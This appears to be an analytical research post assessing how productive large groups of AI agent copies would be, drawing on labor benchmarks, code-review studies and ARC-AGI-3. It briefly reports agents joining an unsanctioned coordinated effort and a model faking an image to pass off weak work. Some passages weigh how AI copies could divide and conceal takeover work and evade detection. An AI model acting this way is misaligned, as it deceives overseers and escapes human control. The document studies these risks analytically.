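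This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system, because they treated it as a single task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the new compiler. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files at the same time.

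Some weak spots remained. The agents couldn't write a small enough version of one component that Linux needs to start on ordinary PC processors, so their compiler calls GCC for that part. Dividing the work this way succeeded, but only because GCC already existed. The compiler's programs also ran slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off, and new features often broke old ones. According to Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, judged the compiler a "competent textbook implementation".

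### Dividing work that has no tests

Both projects had a reliable standard to work towards. Bun's old code showed what each part of the new code should do, and the compiler could be checked against existing test suites and GCC. Neither group had to decide what was worth building. A company choosing a strategy has no finished version to copy.

Copies could try to write their own tests first, and Carlini's experience with Linux suggests that a good check can make it possible to divide a job that seemed indivisible. But a person thought of that check after the agents had got stuck. If copies of one model do the work and also write the tests, both may omit the same things. These cases are therefore strong evidence that large groups can translate, repair and build software against a known standard, but weak evidence about open-ended jobs.

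Large groups of AI agents can coordinate, although controlled experiments have tested only much smaller ones. METR reported in August 2026 that some 700 of about 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a single unsanctioned effort the month before. This counts against any claim that groups of AI agents must break down beyond a handful. However, the number of participants doesn't show how much each agent contributed, or whether 70 agents could have achieved the same result.

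Some of the work in a takeover, such as writing software, would be easy to divide. Dealing with human allies and opponents would be harder to divide, because what one copy says to one person may change what the others should say to everyone else. The copies would have to keep one another informed, which would risk exposing them. A planner could help hide the purpose of the work by telling each worker only about its own part, but those workers would then find it harder to adapt when the plan went wrong.

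## What agents deliver when given whole jobs

The Bun translation and the C compiler were single projects with unusually good tests, so they don't show how often agents can finish an ordinary job. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure that by giving agents many professional tasks and comparing the results with people's work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reported for Epoch AI, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, that in February 2026 the best AI system matched or beat the professionals 74 percent of the time on one test and 4 percent on the other.

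### Freelance projects

The low score comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test by the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The test contains 240 projects, most of them collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork who had already done the work. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. An agent gets the brief and the files and must produce everything the brief asks for, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan with pictures of the redesigned rooms. The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost $633 on average.

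The researchers left out jobs that need physical work, conversation with the client or teamwork, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web viewer, which ruled out some programming. The remaining projects lean towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling, and away from the code and text that AI handles best.

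Three evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The work passes only if most of them think it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version. Evaluators agreed with one another 94 percent of the time.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects (about 6), and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7 percent. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $144,000. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent, and corrupted files in 18 percent. One typical failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in sound editing, logos, reports and interactive charts.

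By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs' July leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has no scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Some of that increase may come from a more generous test setup. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticises the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. The computing budget was $30 per project in the original tests and $150 for Fable 5. If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The real cost should be lower, because the researchers set the limit so that most attempts would finish before reaching it.

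A 16 percent success rate can still be useful if a person can quickly reject the failures. In the original study, evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge each project. At that speed, one person could judge all 240 in about 46 hours and find the 38 that Fable 5 did well. If those 38 were of average length, they would replace about 1,100 hours of freelance work. But a real client would need longer to judge them, because the evaluators had a professional's version to compare with.

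An AI judge was too lenient to replace human ones. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent, so at most about a third of the work it accepted was good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which today's agents do badly both when working and when judging.

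The models' success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer, and if anything rose slightly. On the software tasks behind METR's time horizons, success rates fall as tasks get longer. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Most of the failures therefore probably come from missing skills, not from errors that build up over time.

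### Office tasks

OpenAI's test starts from occupations instead of finished projects. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages, drawn from nine large sectors of the US economy. The researchers hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks and used those for its main results.

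Experts in the same occupation rank unlabelled work from models and professionals, spending more than an hour on each comparison. A model's writing style may still identify it. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 percent of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-5.2 Pro later reached 74 percent.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Mostly finished freelance projects | Tasks written by professionals |
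| Typical output | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| What counts as success | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's | An expert rates it as good as or better than the professional's |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% |
| Best score in July 2026 | 15.8% | no comparable score |

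Success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall with project length, so its longer projects may not explain why its scores are lower than GDPval's. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests the reason is that the Index's briefs are underspecified, as real clients' requests often are, while GDPval's tasks are detailed. However, Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief was complete and asked the freelancers for anything missing. Brand and Burnham also describe both tests as supplying all the relevant information.

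The kind of output is a better explanation, because models are generally weaker with images, sound and 3D shapes than with text. The agents also worked on Linux, which can't run some common professional programs such as Photoshop, so they had to use less capable substitutes. The standards differ too. An expert can prefer the AI's report to a colleague's even if both need more work, whereas evaluators for the Remote Labor Index decide whether the client would accept the result.

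Neither test is much like holding a job, because the agent gets one complete request and nobody changes their mind halfway through. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. They also found that models did worse when the request gave less context. Brand and Burnham expect that even models with near-perfect scores would not replace workers, who would instead spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking.

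### Research without an answer key

AI research matters more to the headcount argument than floor plans do, because Karnofsky expects the copies to find ways to run more copies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each question, and the researchers who had submitted the papers judged what the agents wrote.

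The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions. The original authors rejected both resulting papers, the ones Narayanan and Kapoor cite. According to AI as Normal Technology, the research team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. It found that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They also spent less than half of their budget for running models, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use all of it.

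More copies would probably not have fixed this, because finding the faults was not the main difficulty. The agents' automated reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats to their results and continued with the same unpromising approach.

Even if agents succeeded at half of such projects, they would still fail at both of two projects a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach. The research team disagreed about the cause. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they had become stuck on early conclusions and couldn't use criticism.

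### What the AI companies report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic describe more progress in their own laboratories, but their figures are self-reported. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

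Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so mistakes they share could affect the result.

An AI that "leads" a task still works under human supervision. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and proposes rating the automation of each from 0 to 5, though Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective. "Leads" is level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Only level 5 means working with little or no human involvement. Anthropic also describes its 26 percent as work under human supervision, so the figure doesn't measure how much Claude could do alone.

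The companies' claims can be true even though the papers were rejected. OpenAI's "intern" works on well-defined tasks chosen by people, while Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to decide what was worth testing. An agent can do an intern's work well and still be unable to run a research project.

### More code than finished software

Software development leaves a record at every stage, so researchers can see how much of AI's extra work reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI use. They measured activity in commits, which are saved batches of changes. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised commits by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their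 own brought it to 180 percent.

The gains were much smaller at later stages. The same developers started 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases than developers who didn't use AI, according to MIT Sloan. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

From these data, the economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI effort and human effort. This is very low, and it is measured more directly than the values assumed in most models of weak links. If AI and human effort have equal weight in the formula for combining tasks, and human effort stays fixed, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 percent. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the limit would disappear if AI could also do the work that people now do between writing code and releasing it.

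### Who checks the extra code

Human review could be one of the steps that delay releases. Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the product. If AI multiplies the number of pull requests and the number of reviewers stays the same, unreviewed requests should pile up.

Human review mostly didn't keep up with output at one large employer of programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the company, which introduced a "2x" mandate for its developers. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, developers made about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month. The share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.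 These figures suggest that the number of requests per developer that no person reviewed increased roughly fivefold.

The company had avoided the bottleneck by accepting more code without human review. Quality did not obviously fall. Developers undid more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew faster, so the share they undid fell slightly. This is only partly reassuring, because developers can undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and some faults take a long time to appear.

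When people did review code written by AI, the requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other requests of similar size by the same person in the same month. They also received 9 percent more comments. AI may have worked on more complicated changes, so this doesn't prove that its code was worse.

Code in open-source projects often gets little review too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 percent of accepted pull requests by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little or no ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes accepted faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people reviewed about 80 percent of requests with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those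 with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for how much each person contributed, which suggests it came mainly from a few prolific contributors. Reviewers also left fewer comments per line on all kinds of code.

### Weak skills, slow adoption or human limits

Critics of counting AI copies as workers could take all these results as evidence that the copies are poor workers. Supporters could reply that the copies are good but companies are slow to use them, or that human reviewers hold them back. The evidence supports different explanations for different kinds of work.

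Weak skills are clearly the main reason agents fail projects on the Remote Labor Index. Evaluators rejected more than four fifths of the best model's projects, even though the agents had ample time and software, no company had to reorganise, and no regulator had to approve anything. Weak skills also explain the two rejected research papers, since the agents stopped with money and time left.

Programming is different because the agents' skills are much stronger. These developers were already using the tools, so slow adoption in the ordinary sense can't explain why a 180 percent increase in commits led to only 30 percent more releases. But their employers may not yet have changed how they plan, test and release software, which could take years. Agents may also save their work in smaller pieces than people do, in which case the increase in commits overstates how much extra work they did.

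Where mistakes are easy to undo, companies can skip human review, so the number of reviewers isn't a firm limit on the number of useful AI copies. A software company might let AI fix a faulty button without review, but a hospital that let AI prescribe drugs unsupervised would face much more serious consequences.

Flat app usage may have little to do with AI's abilities. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so a large group of excellent human programmers would face the same difficulty if they all released new apps at once. A lack of extra customers limits the value of the work without showing that the worker is bad.

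The freelance market doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Clients evidently still pay people for this work, perhaps because AI can't finish it or because AI makes more ambitious projects affordable. Both companies also have a commercial interest in showing that AI and freelancers work well together.

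### How large a discount this supports

Epoch's count of 7 million digital workers covers only tasks that AI could do. Test scores give a rough idea of how much the same number of copies could do across a broader mix of work. If 7 million copies each took on a separate project like those in the Remote Labor Index and succeeded at Fable 5's rate of 15.8 percent, they would produce the accepted work of about 1.1 million people. At GDPval's rate of 74 percent, they would match about 5.2 million people. The count could therefore shrink by about a quarter for work like writing reports and by more than four fifths for work like making animations.

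Both figures rest on the assumptions that somebody finds and discards the failures, that the jobs don't depend on one another, and that a copy takes as long over a job as a person would. The results on software releases can't provide a third figure, because they measure people working with AI and don't count the copies involved. Anthropic's 26 percent has a similar problem, since human supervision is part of what it measures.

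Evidence is scarcest for the work that would matter most in a takeover. Both tests leave out negotiation and teamwork, and the only evidence on open-ended research is two rejected papers. AI systems acting against humanity would also lose the people who now intervene in OpenAI's tasks and supervise Claude's, so they could perform worse than the companies report.

The flat usage of apps also matters for Karnofsky's expectation that the copies would earn money for more hardware. If millions of copies release software that nobody has time to use, they will earn much less than we would expect from so many workers, even if the software is good.

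## Whether skills become more even as models improve

In 2026, expert judges rated the best AI system's office work as good as a professional's about three quarters of the time, while agents failed most design and animation projects. Some people expect such gaps to close and others expect them to last, but they are often answering different questions:

- Do the weak skills improve?
- Does the gap between strong and weak skills shrink?
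- Does every skill that a job needs reach human level?

Suppose an AI system has two skills, and a capable person scores 100 at each:

| | Coding | Negotiation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Later, if coding races ahead | 400 | 110 | 290 |
| Later, if coding levels off | 125 | 90 | 35 |

Negotiation improves in both futures. If coding improves even more, the system becomes more uneven, but its copies can do a job that needs both skills. If coding levels off, the gap between the two skills more than halves, but the copies still negotiate worse than a person. A headcount depends on whether the skills a job needs reach human level, and that can happen while the system grows more uneven.

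### Why skills are uneven

AI companies can train models most intensively on tasks where a program can check the answer. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, says that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became a major stage of training that year. In this method, a model attempts maths or programming problems, software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Karpathy says that models therefore "spike" in skill near the fields where this works. Negotiation is much harder to train this way, because no program can reliably score the attempts.

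Gaps in data are another cause. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs reasoning tests for AI, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that current reasoning models can automate a field only if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on their answers. Collecting the data and building tools to check answers is expensive, so the foundation expects companies to start where the investment is profitable. Few companies would pay to teach a model to hide from investigators, but many would pay for better planning, persuasion and computer security, which an AI would also need to take over.

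Some weaknesses come from lacking a single ability that many tasks require. A model that can't keep what it learns will struggle in any job that depends on experience, however much it knows at the start. Adding the missing ability could improve many weak skills at once.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a more general theory, in which training can change a model only so much and some skills receive far more of that change than others. If the theory is right, unevenness is a normal result of training, and a developer with a fixed budget has to give something up to reduce it.

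Weak skills don't always improve. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists earlier studies in which larger models did worse on certain tests or longer reasoning made answers less accurate.

### Toner's case for lasting gaps

Helen Toner works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Her October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes models that got about half of a set of PhD-level questions right but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. She expects this kind of unevenness to last, partly because some tasks are hard to score. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even arranging a child's summer camps has no obvious measure of success.

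Other jobs depend on knowledge that is hard to paste into a model's input. One of Toner's colleagues manages grants through several awkward university websites, and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. In some work, such as military operations, opponents try to make the AI fail. Many jobs that look purely mental also have a physical side, such as an event planner's visit to a venue.

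Opponents matter most for a takeover, since the copies would face them at nearly every stage. Physical work matters less for Karnofsky's argument, because his copies only have to match remote workers. But Toner doubts that remote work can be separated so easily from physical work. An experienced scientist can advise a laboratory by video partly because of decades spent handling equipment.

Toner says AI skills could stay uneven even if AI eventually beats people at most or all things. Her main concern is the order in which skills arrive and the time between them. In the meantime, people could remain useful by covering AI's weak spots. She thinks this would probably help efforts to control powerful AI systems that may not share human goals.

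### How gaps might fill

The opposing view is that general progress raises weak skills too. Results on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues support this only in part. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 at reasoning, vision and hearing, but neither model could store long-term memories.

Developers can also train a model to close a particular gap. Karpathy describes how teams build training exercises similar to what a benchmark measures, until the model does well on the benchmark. He means this as a criticism of benchmarks, but the method could close a real gap if the exercises resembled real work. Improvements that start outside a model can also become part of it. The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as an add-on to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

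If AI takes over AI research, it could also work on its own weaknesses. Toner accepts that people who expect this may be right. But research needs skills that are hard to score, such as judging which question is worth pursuing, so AI's weaknesses could slow the work meant to fix them.

### What scaling does in Gans's model

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows how a system can improve everywhere and stay just as uneven. He imagines all tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them. If a task lies between known points a and b, its expected squared error is

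(distance to a × distance to b) ÷ (distance from a to b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. The average error over a gap of length X is X ÷ 6.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing spends 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet an AI's weak areas more often than a simple average of the gaps implies. When the known points fall at random with density λ, the average gap is 1 ÷ λ, but a task falls, on average, in a gap twice that long and has an expected error of 1 ÷ (3λ).

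Gans treats scaling as an increase in λ. More known points never increase the error on any task, and doubling their number halves the average error. Twice as many pylons on the bridge would cut the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the long spans would still be four times as long as the short ones and take up 80 percent of the crossing.

This doesn't mean that scaling leaves as many tasks out of reach. Suppose the AI is good enough wherever the gap is no more than twice the original average:

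| Density of known points | Share of tasks in gaps that are too long | Chance that a job with 100 separate tasks has none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | almost 0 |
| Doubled | 9% | 0.007% |
| Quadrupled | 0.3% | 74% |

The gaps are equally uneven in every row, relative to their average length, but by the last row most jobs contain no task that is too hard. The last column assumes the tasks are independent.

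Developers could do better by filling the longest gaps first. Doubling the pylons adds two for every 10 metres of bridge. If both went into the 8-metre span, the longest span would be about 2.7 metres, compared with 4 metres if the builders halved every span. Gans calls this kind of improvement regularity and treats it separately from scale.

Gans's basic model also assumes that known points are equally likely to appear anywhere. But if Karpathy is right about training, new points appear mostly where software can check the answers. Mathematics could then fill up with known points while long gaps remained between those in negotiation. Gans notes that such uneven coverage would leave some regions hard even for a very large system.

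### Measuring the spread

Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to put a number on unevenness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). They first express each of a model's scores relative to people:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They limit each z-score to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one extreme score can't dominate. Their jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores. A model that is equally good or equally bad at everything has a J of 0, so a low J doesn't show that a model has reached human level.

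They illustrate the method with a maths contest, AIME, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | z for maths | z for visual puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The index fell because the visual score rose much more than the maths score. But Gemini 3 Pro already had 14.25 of the 15 marks in maths, so it had little room to improve there. A model with perfect marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, even if its real lead in maths was still growing. The limit on z can also hide a growing gap. If one skill rose from 3 to 10 and another from 1 to 2, the real gap would grow from 2 to 8, but the measured gap would shrink from 2 to 1. Morris and colleagues say these two tests only illustrate the method, and they leave proper measurements to later research.

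*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tracked more skills over a longer period. The study used nine tests, modelled partly on a standard IQ test, to measure vocabulary, reasoning, working memory and visual perception in six Gemini models.

| Gemini model | Best test | Worst test | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 96% | 29% | 67 |
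| 1.5 Pro | 97% | 28% | 69 |
| 2.5 Flash | 98% | 53% | 45 |
| 2.5 Pro | 100% | 62% | 38 |
| 3.0 Flash | 100% | 69% | 31 |
| 3.1 Pro | 100% | 80% | 20 |

The weak skills clearly improved, but it is less certain that the gap between them and the strong skills narrowed, because the best score couldn't go above 100 percent. Between the first model and the last, vocabulary errors fell by a factor of eight, from 8 to 1 out of 184 questions, while the error rate for spotting what was missing from a picture fell by only a little more than half, from 47 to 20 percent. In proportional terms, the stronger skill pulled further ahead, though the vocabulary comparison rests on very few errors.

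Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that visual perception has largely stagnated and that more scaling may not fix it. That conclusion seems too strong for the newest model, which found the missing part in 80 percent of pictures, compared with 53 percent for 2.5 Flash. They also gave the models similar algebra problems in words and in pictures. For several generations, models scored lower on the picture version, but 3.1 Pro scored 97 percent on both. The new tests are scaled to models instead of people, so they don't measure whether the weakest skill has reached human level.

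### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking recent improvement in a weak skill was on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test whether an AI can learn something new without relying on what it already knows. Each task is a simple game on a coloured grid, with no instructions, words or familiar symbols. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

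The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with a human baseline:

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4 percent. An AI with a very low score can therefore still have some real ability. The foundation says humans can solve every game, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

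When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model receives at each move. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and it carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep.

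With a different harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9 percent. This harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. It made more difference than the amount of reasoning the model did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

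OpenAI had found the same problem in July with its older model GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in better scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

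Much of what looked like an inability to learn was therefore a lack of memory, which ordinary software could supply. Memory wasn't the only weakness, since Sol scored far below Astra even with that software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, because they come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8 percent. That is the fairer comparison between models, but anyone running copies would choose the software that works best.

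In the March paper, a harness handcrafted for particular games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. The Provider Adapter uses general features that weren't built for these games, so success with it is better evidence of a flexible skill.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

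Researchers still disagree about which skill the earlier models lacked. The March paper argues that seeing the grid was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could solve some games when it had the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. When the cause of a weak skill is unclear, it's hard to predict which related skills will improve with it.

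The games are also much simpler than most jobs. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Learning a game in one session doesn't show that a model can learn a job over six months.

### Which weaknesses get tested

People who design new tests look for things AI does badly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the ARC tests as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that each version responds to limits revealed by progress on the previous one. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting tests are a poor measure of how common those weaknesses are.

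Suppose models fail at 20 of 100 skills, and researchers build a test for each of the 20. If later models master 15 of them, researchers will retire those tests and focus on the other 5. Models will still score near zero on the newest tests, although the number of weak skills has fallen by three quarters. Rapid gains on such tests can also mislead, because the tests give developers a clear target. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the code was not in the prompt, which suggests that its training included a lot of ARC material.

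Tests can also make AI skills look more even than they are. Karpathy notes that benchmarks nearly always use tasks that software can check, which also suit the strongest training methods. Skills that are hard to score get less training and less testing, so the largest remaining gaps may be in skills that few tests cover.

Several weaknesses from the second half of 2026 fit Toner's account. In Irregular's tests, Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, a skill that depends on opponents. The agents that wrote the two rejected research papers did the engineering well but chose poor research directions, and the quality of those choices is hard to score automatically.

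The Remote Labor Index is less prone to selection bias, because most of its projects came from work that freelancers had already sold, whether or not AI could do it. By July 2026 its best score had also risen, although evaluators still rejected most of the AI's work. A better measure would test each new generation of models for several years on the same sample of whole jobs, chosen without regard to how hard they are for AI.
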